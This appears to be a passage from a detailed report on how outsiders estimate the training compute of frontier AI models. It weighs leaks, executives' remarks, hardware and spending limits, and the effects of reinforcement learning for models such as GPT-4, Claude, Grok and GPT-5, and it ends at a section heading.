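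Epoch AI's estimate isn't clearly independent either. Epoch AI says it based the estimate on the training hardware and duration and labels it "low-precision", but its list of large models doesn't show when it made the estimate. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models* takes hardware and duration details from developers or from "credible third-party reporting", and OpenAI provided none for GPT-4. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, uses a duration of 90 to 100 days from Epoch AI's database, the same as in the leak. The match would be impressive if Epoch AI had reached 2.1e25 before July 2023. If it reached or revised the number later, the match mainly shows that it used the same inputs.

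Any error in the estimate of GPT-4's training compute would carry over into other work that uses GPT-4 as a unit of measurement. Lee calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 GPT-4-sized training runs a month. If training GPT-4 really took 4.2e25 FLOP, the site could do between 11 and 12.

The thread itself also warrants caution because it mixes reported facts with its author's opinions, including a theory that OpenAI had a secret collection of college textbooks. It also puts the compute for one token at 560 trillion FLOP, when 280 billion active parameters imply 560 billion. The error doesn't affect the training total, but it suggests that nobody checked the text carefully before it spread.

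Earlier reports support parts of the leak. In March 2023 the news site Semafor, citing eight people familiar with the company's history, reported that GPT-4 had a trillion parameters. In June a rumor described it as eight experts of 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. The Decoder treated the July leak as confirming most of what people such as the programmer George Hotz had already said. The June rumor's total is close to the leak's, but the designs differ, and training compute depends on the design. If two of eight 220-billion-parameter experts handled each token, at least 440 billion parameters would be active, and training on 13 trillion tokens would take 3.4e25 FLOP. No one knows whether the June rumor and the July article had different sources.

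SemiAnalysis probably had sources of its own. In January 2023, two months before GPT-4's release, it published *The AI Brick Wall*, which Patel and Wong later described as revealing the model's design at a high level. This makes it less likely that the July article only repeated rumors, but the sources may not have known the exact number of tokens.

### What can be worked out without the leak

Evidence from outside the July article allows a rough check. OpenAI wrote that it had spent eight months on safety work before launching GPT-4, so the main training must have ended around August 2022. Nvidia's H100 wasn't shipping yet, so the A100 was the best chip OpenAI could have rented in quantity. Microsoft's 2020 announcement suggests at least 10,000 GPUs, and the Morgan Stanley note suggests no more than about 25,000. OpenAI had released an early GPT-3.5 model in March 2022, which makes a training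 run of three to six months plausible.

At the usual utilization of 30 to 50%, these assumptions give between 7e24 FLOP (10,000 chips for three months at 30%) and 6e25 FLOP (25,000 chips for six months at 50%). Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1e25 FLOP is near the middle of this range on a logarithmic scale, about a factor of 3 from either end. This is evidence for the estimate, though much weaker than the apparent agreement to within a few percent. The weakest assumption is the upper limit on chips, because it relies on a bank's second-hand report about a different model.

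The hardware also rules out very large errors. If GPT-4's true compute were 31 times Epoch AI's estimate, the widest error any of Epoch AI's grades allows, it would be 6.5e26 FLOP. At the leaked utilization, 25,000 A100s would need almost eight years to do that much arithmetic.

Epoch AI reached a similar figure from test scores, estimating that GPT-4 Turbo was trained with 2.2e25 FLOP. This estimate doesn't use the leaked hardware figures, but it is for a later version of GPT-4 rather than the original, and the method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average in Epoch AI's own test.

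Another developer, Inflection AI, announced that its model Inflection-2.5 had used 40% of GPT-4's training compute, but this claim is harder to interpret. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, 40% would be 8.4e24 FLOP, but Inflection had already reported 1e25 for the weaker Inflection-2. Epoch AI therefore assumed that Inflection-2.5 had used at least as much and recorded 1e25 for it. If that assumption is right, the 40% figure implies that GPT-4 took at least 2.5e25 FLOP. But unless Inflection had inside information about GPT-4, its 40% figure must rest on an outside estimate.

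### Altman's hundred million dollars

Altman's remark about cost has the clear advantage of predating the leak. At an event in April 2023, someone asked him whether training GPT-4 had cost $100 million, and he said it had cost more.

The amount of compute this implies depends on the price of a chip-hour. The leaked thread's estimate of $63 million for the final run was based on a price of $1 per A100-hour. At that price and 34% utilization, $100 million would buy 3.8e25 FLOP, or half as much (1.9e25) at $2 per hour. Both figures are within a factor of 2 of Epoch AI's estimate, so the remark fits the leak reasonably well.

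But Altman didn't say what the money had paid for, and if it covered more than the final run, that run may have cost much less. "More than" also sets no upper limit. *Report on Frontier Model Training* puts the cost of the hardware for the final run at about $60 million to rent or about $500 million to buy. Altman's answer is compatible with the $60 million figure if he was including other costs, and with the $500 million figure without that assumption.

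The same report cites a leaked OpenAI budget, apparently from a different leak, that helps set an upper limit. OpenAI expected to spend $416 million on computing and data in 2022, the year it trained GPT-4. At $1 per A100-hour and 34% utilization, that whole sum would have bought 1.6e26 FLOP. The final run must have used much less, because OpenAI also had to pay for data, experiments and its existing products. The budget therefore rules out the 2.9e27 FLOP inferred from the loss chart, but it doesn't rule out an error of a factor of 2 or 3 in Epoch AI's estimate.

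### Was Huang confirming GPT-4's size?

In March 2024, at Nvidia's annual developer conference, Jensen Huang used a mixture-of-experts model with 1.8 trillion parameters to show how much faster the new Blackwell chips were. He said OpenAI's most advanced model was about that size. Many people took this as confirmation of the leak. Huang was in a position to know, because OpenAI trained on Nvidia's chips and Nvidia's engineers work closely with its largest customers.

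His wording suggests that he was repeating public numbers, since he said that training such a model had "apparently" taken three to five months on 25,000 chips of the A100's generation. The figures of 1.8 trillion parameters and 25,000 chips had been public for eight months by then, and a supplier that knew a customer's secrets would have good reason to use the public numbers on stage. The duration he gave was vaguer than the one in the leak. At 34% utilization, three to five months on 25,000 A100s is 2.1e25 to 3.4e25 FLOP.

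Huang's remark is still some evidence. OpenAI's engineers were bound to hear about it, so he would probably have avoided the example if he had known it was badly wrong. But it adds little to what the leak tells us about the training compute, because he gave no token count and his chip count may have come from the same source as everyone else's.

### Has OpenAI ever confirmed a figure?

OpenAI is not known to have confirmed any figure for GPT-4's training compute, parameters or tokens. Altman's remark was only about cost, and the technical report contains only ratios. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it planned to share further technical details with third parties who could advise it on transparency.

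The lawsuit *Musk v. OpenAI* could have revealed GPT-4's training compute. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Both sides had to hand over internal documents, and The Verge's *Evidence exhibits Elon Musk Sam Altman OpenAI trial* (2026) lists the exhibits made public, including early emails between Altman and Musk. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that all three men testified during the three-week trial, and that the judge accepted the jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims. The dispute was about the company's purpose and control, so neither side had much need to establish the compute figure. None is known to have come out of the trial, though one may yet turn up in the exhibits or transcripts.

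## Can leaks and executives' remarks serve as the truth to check against?

As with GPT-4, the only figures from inside the company for most closed models are leaks and executives' remarks, so researchers often have only a weak reference value or none at all. Some of these figures are false, and even a true one can be useless as a check if it is too vague or if the estimator already used it to make the estimate.

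### Four tests for a remark or a leak

The first consideration is whether the speaker knew the figure. The head of a company can look up what one of its own models cost, but people also make confident claims about other companies. Alexandr Wang, who ran the data-labeling company Scale AI, had no obvious way of knowing how many chips DeepSeek had when he gave a number in January 2025. With a leak, the person who passed on the figure must also have understood it.

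The speaker may also have gained from giving a high or low figure. That incentive suggests whether the figure is more likely to be too high or too low, though it doesn't make the figure false. In April 2026, SpaceX said its GPUs had the combined power of 1 million H100s (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The company had bought xAI two months earlier and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had good reason to choose the largest number it could defend.

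Figures for the same chip stock can also differ because they use different units. At about the same time, the technology news site The Information put xAI's stock at around 500,000 Nvidia GPUs, half of SpaceX's figure. Both figures can be right, because SpaceX was counting H100-equivalents (H100e), and a Blackwell chip in a large system is worth about 2.5 of them. For example, 200,000 Hopper and 300,000 Blackwell chips would come to 950,000 H100e.

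Finally, the figure has to be independent of the estimate. Epoch AI derived its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 3.4e25 FLOP, from Anthropic's comments about the cost of training, so those comments can't confirm the estimate, even if they were honest. A figure that fails only this test is still useful as an input to an estimate.

### What Amodei's remark about Claude 3.5 Sonnet implies

In a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek and export controls, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's to train (I won't give an exact number)". He was in a position to know, but he also had a reason to prefer a low figure. He was disputing the idea that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions, and a lower figure for Claude made DeepSeek's advantage look smaller.

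Converting the remark into FLOP requires an exact sum of money, a price per chip-hour, a number format and a utilization rate. The table shows two sets of assumptions, both for H100s, although the remark doesn't identify the chips.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of training | $40 million | $80 million |
| Price per H100-hour | $4 | $2 |
| H100-hours | 10 million | 40 million |
| Peak speed (FLOP per second) | 9.89e14 (16-bit) | 1.979e15 (8-bit) |
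| Utilization | 30% | 50% |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.1e25 | 1.4e26 |

Amodei's remark would be true in both cases, but the results differ by a factor of 13. The cost, the price and the number format each account for a factor of 2, and utilization accounts for the remaining factor of 1.7.

Other evidence makes the high case less likely. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* reports that Anthropic trained the model nine to twelve months before the essay, so in the first months of 2024. Meta still used 16-bit arithmetic for Llama 3.1 405B, another 2024 model. A utilization of 50% would also be exceptional for 8-bit training, since DeepSeek-V3 reached about 23% on Epoch AI's assumptions. Changing only the number format to 16-bit lowers the high case to 7.1e25 FLOP, which is still almost 7 times the low case.

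The money may also have covered more than the final run. If half of a $40 million total had paid for experiments, the low-case estimate for the final run would fall to about 5e24 FLOP. Amodei did rule out one possible hidden cost, writing that no larger or more expensive model was involved in the training.

Epoch AI used test scores to estimate that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6e25 FLOP to train. Amodei's remark is therefore an independent check, and the estimate falls near the middle of the range it implies. But an estimate three times lower or higher would also have fallen within that range. The test-score method is typically off by a factor of 2.2, and comparing an estimate with such a wide range can't reveal an error of that size.

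The remark is more useful for catching large errors. Rumors at the time put the model's cost in the billions, which was wrong unless Amodei was lying. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization in 16-bit, $1 billion would buy about 7e26 FLOP, 20 times Epoch AI's estimate.

No such check is available for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic is not known to have published a FLOP figure. Even a statement that the model took less than 1e26 FLOP would add little, since 1e26 is already the top of the range Epoch AI derived from the cost comments.

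### The xAI statements behind Grok 3 and Grok 4

Epoch AI's estimates for xAI's models rely unusually heavily on company statements. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 1e26 FLOP (4.6e26).

Musk announced that Grok 3's pretraining was complete "with 10X more compute than Grok 2", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. Epoch AI puts Grok 2 at 3.0e25 FLOP, so ten times as much would be 3.0e26. Musk also gave a multiple of 15, which would be 4.5e26, almost exactly Epoch AI's figure for Grok 3. But he may have been comparing the number of chips. He said that xAI had used fewer than 8,000 GPUs for Grok 2, and it had about 100,000 for Grok 3. Both results also depend on the accuracy of the Grok 2 figure, which itself relies on statements from xAI.

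Outsiders can also estimate Grok 3's training compute from its hardware. xAI had its first 100,000 H100s running by September 2024 and finished pretraining by January 2025, so the run took four months at most. The company then advertised a cluster of about 200,000 GPUs, but it added the second half too late for those chips to do much of the pretraining. Using the advertised number would have roughly doubled the estimate. The trade magazine R&D World cited a reported total of about 200 million GPU-hours, or 83 days on 100,000 chips, which fits the dates.

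To reach 4.6e26 FLOP in 200 million hours, each H100 would have had to average 65% of its 16-bit peak or 32% of its 8-bit peak. The 16-bit figure would be far above the usual range, so Epoch AI's estimate is plausible only if xAI did much of the training in 8-bit. With 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization, the same hours give 2.8e26 FLOP, close to ten times Grok 2. The estimate for Grok 3 could therefore be too high by a factor of about 1.6 even if all of xAI's statements are true.

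In *Grok 4 training resources*, Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours to train by starting from Grok 3 and making another assumption, about how much xAI had scaled up the training. It describes xAI's public statements as "often vague". Its figures for electricity use (310 gigawatt-hours) and cost ($490 million) can't be used to check the estimate, because it calculated both from the same chip-hours.

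The most specific statement about Grok 4 was also a multiple. xAI said it had used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for reaching goals, as it had for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. The multiple is hard to use without the amount for Grok 3. If both models used 4.6e26 FLOP for pretraining, and reinforcement learning for Grok 3 took another 1% of that, Grok 4's total would be 5.1e26, in line with Epoch AI's figure of 5e26. If it took another 10%, the total would be 9.2e26.

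### The memo about 11% utilization

In spring 2026, a leak suggested that xAI was using its chips very inefficiently. The earliest known report, Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*, published on 8 April, quoted an internal memo by Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX executive who had just become xAI's president. Nicolls called the training performance of xAI's compute "embarrassingly low", though the article gave no percentage, and he planned to improve it significantly within two months.

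The number came from The Information, which credited Business Insider with the earlier report. A person who had seen the data in an internal memo said utilization had been around 11% "in recent weeks". A researcher at a rival company called that appallingly low but added that most of xAI's competitors struggled to get above 40%.

If Grok 3 and Grok 4 were also trained at the memo's 11% utilization, Epoch AI's estimates would be far too high. The 11% could refer to the 16-bit or the 8-bit peak, so the table shows both.

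| Model | H100-hours | Epoch AI's estimate (FLOP) | At 11% of 16-bit peak | At 11% of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 200 million (reported) | 4.6e26 | 7.8e25 | 1.6e26 |
| Grok 4 | 246 million (estimated) | 5e26 | 9.6e25 | 1.9e26 |

The estimates would be too high by a factor of 2.6 to 5.9. If the 16-bit reading is correct, neither model would reach 1e26 FLOP, and Grok 3 would no longer be the first model above that level in Epoch AI's data.

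But the memo doesn't cover the period in which xAI trained these models. Its "recent weeks" were in early 2026, more than a year after xAI finished pretraining Grok 3 and many months after it released Grok 4 in July 2025. The hardware had also changed. Bug's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1*, a Croatian article relaying a Bloomberg report, describes an attempt to join three campuses into one cluster, two of them more than ten miles from the original Colossus site. Delays between the campuses slowed training, and faster chips had to wait for older ones. Both problems would have been less severe for Grok 3, which xAI pretrained on H100s at a single site.

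Musk's statement that Grok 3 took ten times as much compute as Grok 2 also counts against applying the 11% utilization figure to Grok 3. If Grok 2 took 3.0e25 FLOP, the results in the table would mean that Grok 3 took only 2.6 to 5.2 times as much. The 11% figure could be consistent with Musk's statement if xAI's utilization was just as poor for Grok 2, but there is no evidence of that.

It's also unclear what the 11% measured. Utilization normally describes chips during a training run, but The Information also discussed chips that do little between bursts of training, while researchers analyze their results. If the memo averaged over all of xAI's GPUs, the 11% would be much less informative about any one run, because half the GPUs could have been idle while the others ran at 22%.

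Nicolls had access to the data, and an admission of poor performance is usually more credible than a boast. But a new manager who promises a quick improvement also benefits from a low starting point. Wccftech's headline, *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*, then changed the figure's meaning by suggesting that about 60,000 chips were working and the rest were switched off. At 11% utilization, every chip could be running a job but spending most of its time waiting for data.

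The leak is therefore a reason to widen the ranges of the estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4, but not to cut the estimates by a factor of 3 or more. Epoch AI normally expects utilization between 30 and 50%, and one of the largest owners of AI chips apparently fell far below that for weeks.

### Remarks that held up

Doubts about an executive's figure can also be wrong. When Musk said in 2024 that xAI was running 100,000 H100s in Memphis, The Information wrote that he might be overstating how many worked as a single cluster, because no other company had connected so many. Industry experts also questioned whether the site had enough electricity. That September, Semafor's *Elon Musk's new Memphis data center hits an AI milestone* supported his claim, citing people familiar with the matter. An outsider who had discounted Musk's number because he likes to boast would have underestimated the cluster.

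The site's later size is another example. IFP's list for June 2025 gave 230,000 chips, and Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed architecture design* gave more than 220,000 when Anthropic leased the site in May 2026. The two counts are within 5% of each other, but both may have come from xAI.

Figures that executives give to investors deserve more weight, because a false one can lead to a lawsuit. The Trainium2 count that Amazon's executives gave on their earnings call matched the one in the written release, but both came from Amazon on the same day, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

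Company statements are most useful when they give a physical quantity that outsiders can convert. OpenAI disclosed the total power capacity of its data centers, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* converted it to about 1.7 million H100e. The conversion requires assumptions about the mix of chips and the power used for cooling, but outsiders know the power ratings of Nvidia's chips and can compare the stated capacity with permits and satellite images of the sites. They can't check a dollar figure such as "a few $10M's" that way.

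## Why has frontier training compute become harder to estimate since reasoning models?

The formulas for training compute work best when nearly all of it goes into pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. This was true of most language models until about September 2024. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts their pre-training at 100 times the compute of the later stages (post-training), so ignoring post-training made an outside estimate only about 1% too low. Then OpenAI and its rivals began releasing reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. These models get much of their ability from reinforcement learning after pre-training, and developers publish very little about how much compute that takes.

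### What reinforcement learning adds

In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem, such as a math question or a programming task. A program or another model grades the attempts, and training then adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, about 2 FLOP per active parameter, while training on it takes about 6. A rough formula is therefore:

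reinforcement-learning compute ≈ active parameters × (2 × tokens generated + 6 × tokens used for training)

The formula leaves out grading, but its inputs are the bigger problem. The number of tokens depends on the number of problems, the number of attempts at each and the length of each attempt. Suppose a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters, makes 16 attempts at each of a million problems, and each attempt is 10,000 tokens long. If the developer trains on all the attempts, the total is 4.7e22 FLOP, or 1.4% of V3's pre-training compute. With 64 attempts of 40,000 tokens each, the total is 7.6e23 FLOP, or 23%. An outsider would have trouble telling from the finished model which of these had happened.

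Counting chip-hours doesn't help much because memory speed limits text generation, making utilization low and hard to guess. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives utilization for reinforcement learning at two Chinese developers as 5 to 20% in its description of the method but 1 to 10% in its appendix.

The chip count and duration of reinforcement learning for Reflection's model Beam are public, but the compute used is still hard to estimate. Reflection used 10,500 GB300 chips over four weeks, which is about 7 million chip-hours if all of them ran throughout. A GB300's 16-bit peak is about 2.5e15 FLOP per second, so the total would be 6.4e23 FLOP at 1% utilization and 1.3e25 FLOP at 20%. Beam's pre-training took 3.3e24 FLOP, so reinforcement learning could have taken a fifth as much compute as pre-training or almost four times as much.

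### Whose compute is it?

Developers also train models on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. In distillation, a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's training compute should then include the compute used to train the larger one, but doesn't answer the question.

Estimates of a smaller model's training compute can change a great deal depending on whether they include the compute used to train the larger model that generated its data. For example, training a larger model with 300 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 2.7e25 FLOP, 45 times the 6e23 FLOP it would take to generate 1 trillion tokens for the smaller model. If several smaller models are trained on the same larger model's output, adding its full training compute to each of them would count it several times.

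Sometimes the larger model belongs to a competitor. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. Anthropic paid for Claude's training, so none of that compute would appear in MiniMax's accounts or data centers.

In Epoch AI's database, a model's training compute total includes the compute used to train any pre-trained component, but not the compute used for fine-tuning. That rule was easier to apply when fine-tuning was a small final step. Two researchers who agree on how a model was trained could now report quite different totals, depending on what they count.

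### Did GPT-5 take less compute than GPT-4.5?

OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. In September 2025, Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, released the month before, had broken this pattern and was very likely trained with less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI estimated that new reasoning techniques in post-training let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold and still get the same performance. In its hypothetical example, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, a developer spending the same $2 million on post-training would need only $20 million of pre-training to match that performance. Epoch AI calls the factor of ten a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies from test to test.

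This explains why OpenAI could have used less compute for GPT-5. OpenAI could also have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but according to Epoch AI, it lacked the time. Experiments on larger models are slower and more expensive, and good post-training problems take time to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Epoch AI therefore thinks OpenAI chose a smaller model and scaled up its post-training as far as it could.

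Most of this is reasoning about OpenAI's incentives, so it is better evidence of which of the two models used more compute than of how much either used. The comparison also depends on GPT-4.5's compute, for which Epoch AI's publications give different estimates. Its list of models above 1e25 FLOP gives 6.4e25 FLOP. Its analysis of OpenAI's spending instead assumes that training GPT-4.5 took 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and 90 to 165 days, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. At 40% of their peak 16-bit throughput, those chips would perform between 1.2e26 and 5.6e26 FLOP, or 2 to 9 times the figure in the list.

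The higher figures are more plausible. Utilization would have to be as low as 21% for even the smallest and shortest of those runs to total 6.4e25 FLOP. The list's entry for Claude Opus 4 also groups GPT-4.5 with Grok 3, which the list puts at 4.6e26 FLOP. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes GPT-4.5 as a tenfold increase in pre-training over GPT-4, which would be about 2.1e26 FLOP.

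The hardest part of GPT-5's training compute to estimate is the share used for reinforcement learning. For o1, o3 and OpenAI's other early reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that reinforcement learning used 1 to 30% as much compute as training the base model, which it presumed was GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini. That range covers models announced by early 2025, and the share may have grown quickly afterwards. Epoch AI cites one estimate that developers could increase reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% to 100% of pre-training compute in eight months if pre-training compute stayed the same. GPT-5 came out eleven months after OpenAI's first reasoning model.

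The table shows how this changes the total. It assumes that GPT-5's pre-training fell within Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o, 1e25 to 5e25 FLOP, which is a guess because OpenAI hasn't published the model's size. The shares above 30% are hypothetical.

| Reinforcement learning as a share of pre-training | Total if pre-training took 1e25 FLOP | Total if pre-training took 5e25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0e25 | 5.1e25 |
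| 30% | 1.3e25 | 6.5e25 |
| 100% | 2.0e25 | 1.0e26 |
| 200% | 3.0e25 | 1.5e26 |

If the share is between 1 and 30%, the highest total is about 6 times the lowest, and nearly all of that spread comes from pre-training. If the share could be as high as 200%, the factor rises to 15.

Epoch AI is probably right to rank GPT-4.5 above GPT-5 in training compute. Only one of the eight totals for GPT-5, the 1.5e26 in the bottom row, exceeds 1.2e26, the lowest hardware-based estimate for GPT-4.5. But three of them exceed the list's figure for GPT-4.5, 6.4e25, so a reader who trusted the list would have good reason to doubt the ranking.

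Epoch AI also predicted that GPT-6 would take more compute to train than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* compares its test scores with those of other models. But there is no known published estimate of its training compute, so the prediction remains untested.

### What developers still publish

According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), OpenAI documented GPT-3 in a long research paper, but since GPT-4o it has documented its models in a fragmented mix of system cards, launch posts and model pages. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most compute-intensive models. Of the 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without training code.

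The same report plots a continuing rise in training compute, on the grounds that outsiders can estimate compute even when developers don't report it. This is only partly reassuring, because the direct methods need inputs that developers have stopped publishing. The usual fallback is to infer compute from test scores, which isn't suitable for reasoning models.

*Misinformation by Omission* (2025) measured how disclosure has changed over time, using Epoch AI's collection of notable models. The paper is mainly about environmental impact, but its "indirect disclosure" category covers models whose developers published training compute data or released the weights. By the first quarter of 2025, developers of most new notable models provided neither of these, nor any direct environmental data. Models without disclosure accounted for 84% of language-model use, measured in tokens.

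The best-known measure of openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on 100 indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reported that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. Training compute was among the topics on which companies revealed least. *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (Exame, 2026) urges caution about the fall because the 2025 edition changed the indicators and added companies, including xAI, which scored only 14. But some companies did become more secretive. The changed indicators cannot explain why the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, 6.00e23 FLOP, in 2024 but not in 2025.

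Developers that release their weights are easier to study, although they have also been disclosing less. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 such releases against 24 of the index's indicators. Between one release and the next in the same family, developers stopped meeting an indicator 38 times and began meeting one 28 times. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over its last few releases. Only two of the 41 releases met the indicator for compute used in the final training run.

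That last result overstates the problem because the indicator is strict, and some reports failed it even though they gave GPU-hours. The audit also found that 37 of the 41 releases stated the size of the training data, and anyone who has the weights can count the parameters. Outsiders can therefore still use the rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token for most of these models. The rule gives only pre-training compute, and the audit did not cover what developers reveal about reinforcement learning.

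Estimates for closed models have become scarce. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, eight have no FLOP figure, including o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The list contains no models from 2026, but it is out of date. It also lacks Grok 4, for which Epoch AI has published an estimate elsewhere, so a model's absence doesn't prove that no estimate exists. None of the ten insights that Epoch AI published between 16 September and 18 November 2026 is about the training compute of a particular model. In November, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) named Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon as the top two models on one widely used index. No public estimate of training compute is known for either, or for any other closed frontier model of 2026.

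### Upper limits from data centers

Without details of the run, outsiders can still estimate the most compute the developer could have used, based on the capacity of its data centers and a limit on how long a run lasts. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a developer would do better to start later. It finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year and at that rate would reach nine months around 2027.

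According to Lee, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 GPT-4-sized training runs a month in December 2025, or about 4.8e26 FLOP a month. Nine months at that rate would total 4.3e27 FLOP, almost nine times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. A model trained there could have used any amount of compute below that limit. Training in 8-bit would roughly double the limit.

A compute limit based on a single site may also be too low, because developers can spread a run over several data centers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a 2025 study of a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites. Reinforcement learning suits this approach because separate groups of chips can generate attempts with little communication between them. A limit that holds regardless of location has to count all of the developer's chips.

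OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have disclosed its total capacity over several years. It reported about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100e. At 40% utilization in 8-bit, the 2025 fleet could do about 3.2e28 FLOP in nine months, more than 60 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. OpenAI needed much of that fleet to serve users and run experiments, so this upper limit is almost no help in estimating the training compute of any one model. Capacity is more useful for showing that a small developer could not have done a training run of a given size.

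### Clues from speed and price

Users can measure how fast a closed model generates text, but they can't work out its size from speed alone because they can't see how many chips are serving it. Larger models tend to be slower because the chips have to read the active parameters from memory to generate each token. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second, so at one byte per parameter, a model with 50 billion active parameters could generate at most about 67 tokens per second for one user on a single chip. A model with 400 billion active parameters could reach the same speed on eight H100s.

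Price is a weaker clue because it also depends on the profit margin and on how many users share the chips. Epoch AI's figures for 2024 imply that running models for users cost OpenAI about half its revenue, but the margin on a particular model could be quite different. A cheap, fast model may also be a distilled version of a much larger one.

Even if analysts knew a model's exact size, they would still need to know how much data it was trained on. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs 6e24 FLOP for pre-training on 10 trillion tokens and 6e25 on 100 trillion. Analysts can't infer the number of tokens, or the amount of reinforcement learning that followed, from the model's speed and price.

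### Research spending and the final run

Company spending is the most informative of the substitutes, but research spending covers more than the cost of one model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. The figure comes from documents OpenAI gave to investors that September, so it includes a projection for the last quarter. Final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of it. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, models that OpenAI never released and other research.

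Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

| Company | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's share is uncertain because about 40% of its estimated final-run spending went on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose compute the researchers had to guess. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4 to 23.5%. All the shares are of spending. Experiments usually run at lower utilization than final runs, so final runs probably make up a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

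An outsider who knew only a company's research spending could roughly estimate its total spending on final runs by taking 10 to 20% of that figure. But Epoch AI calculated OpenAI's 9.6% partly from its own estimate of GPT-4.5's chips and training time, so an outsider can't use that percentage to check the estimate.

Spending works better as an upper limit, especially for smaller companies whose accounts are public. At $1.50 per chip-hour, the low end of Denain and Wu's price range, MiniMax's research budget of $141 million would have bought 94 million hours on Nvidia's H800, or 1.2e26 FLOP at 35% of the 16-bit peak. MiniMax therefore could not have trained a model on the scale of Grok 3 that year, even if it had spent the whole budget on one run. The same calculation for OpenAI's $5 billion gives about 4e27 FLOP, 7 times the highest hardware-based estimate for GPT-4.5.

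The total compute used to develop a model can rise from one model to the next while the compute used in the final training run falls, so the final run can be a misleading guide to the total. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall than developing GPT-4.5, although the final run took less. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You says the big companies are using a lot of compute for experiments to find which training recipes work best.

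Denain and Wu most lack reliable spending figures, so they expect better data if OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX go public. But a prospectus like MiniMax's gives total research spending, so outsiders would still have to estimate how much of it went into any one model.

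## How closely did outside counts of xAI's Colossus chips match the later filing?

The outside count of the first group of chips at xAI's Colossus 2 was almost exactly right, but forecasts of how fast the site would grow were much less accurate, as were some of Elon Musk's announcements. Any upper limit based on a data center's capacity depends on how well the chips inside have been estimated. Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, both in Memphis, Tennessee, offer the best test of such estimates because outsiders published figures for both sites before xAI's owner, SpaceX, had to. SpaceX filed a registration statement for its sale of shares on 20 May 2026, according to Willison (2026). SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 1 June and lists several groups of chips with the power each group uses.

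### From fans to chips

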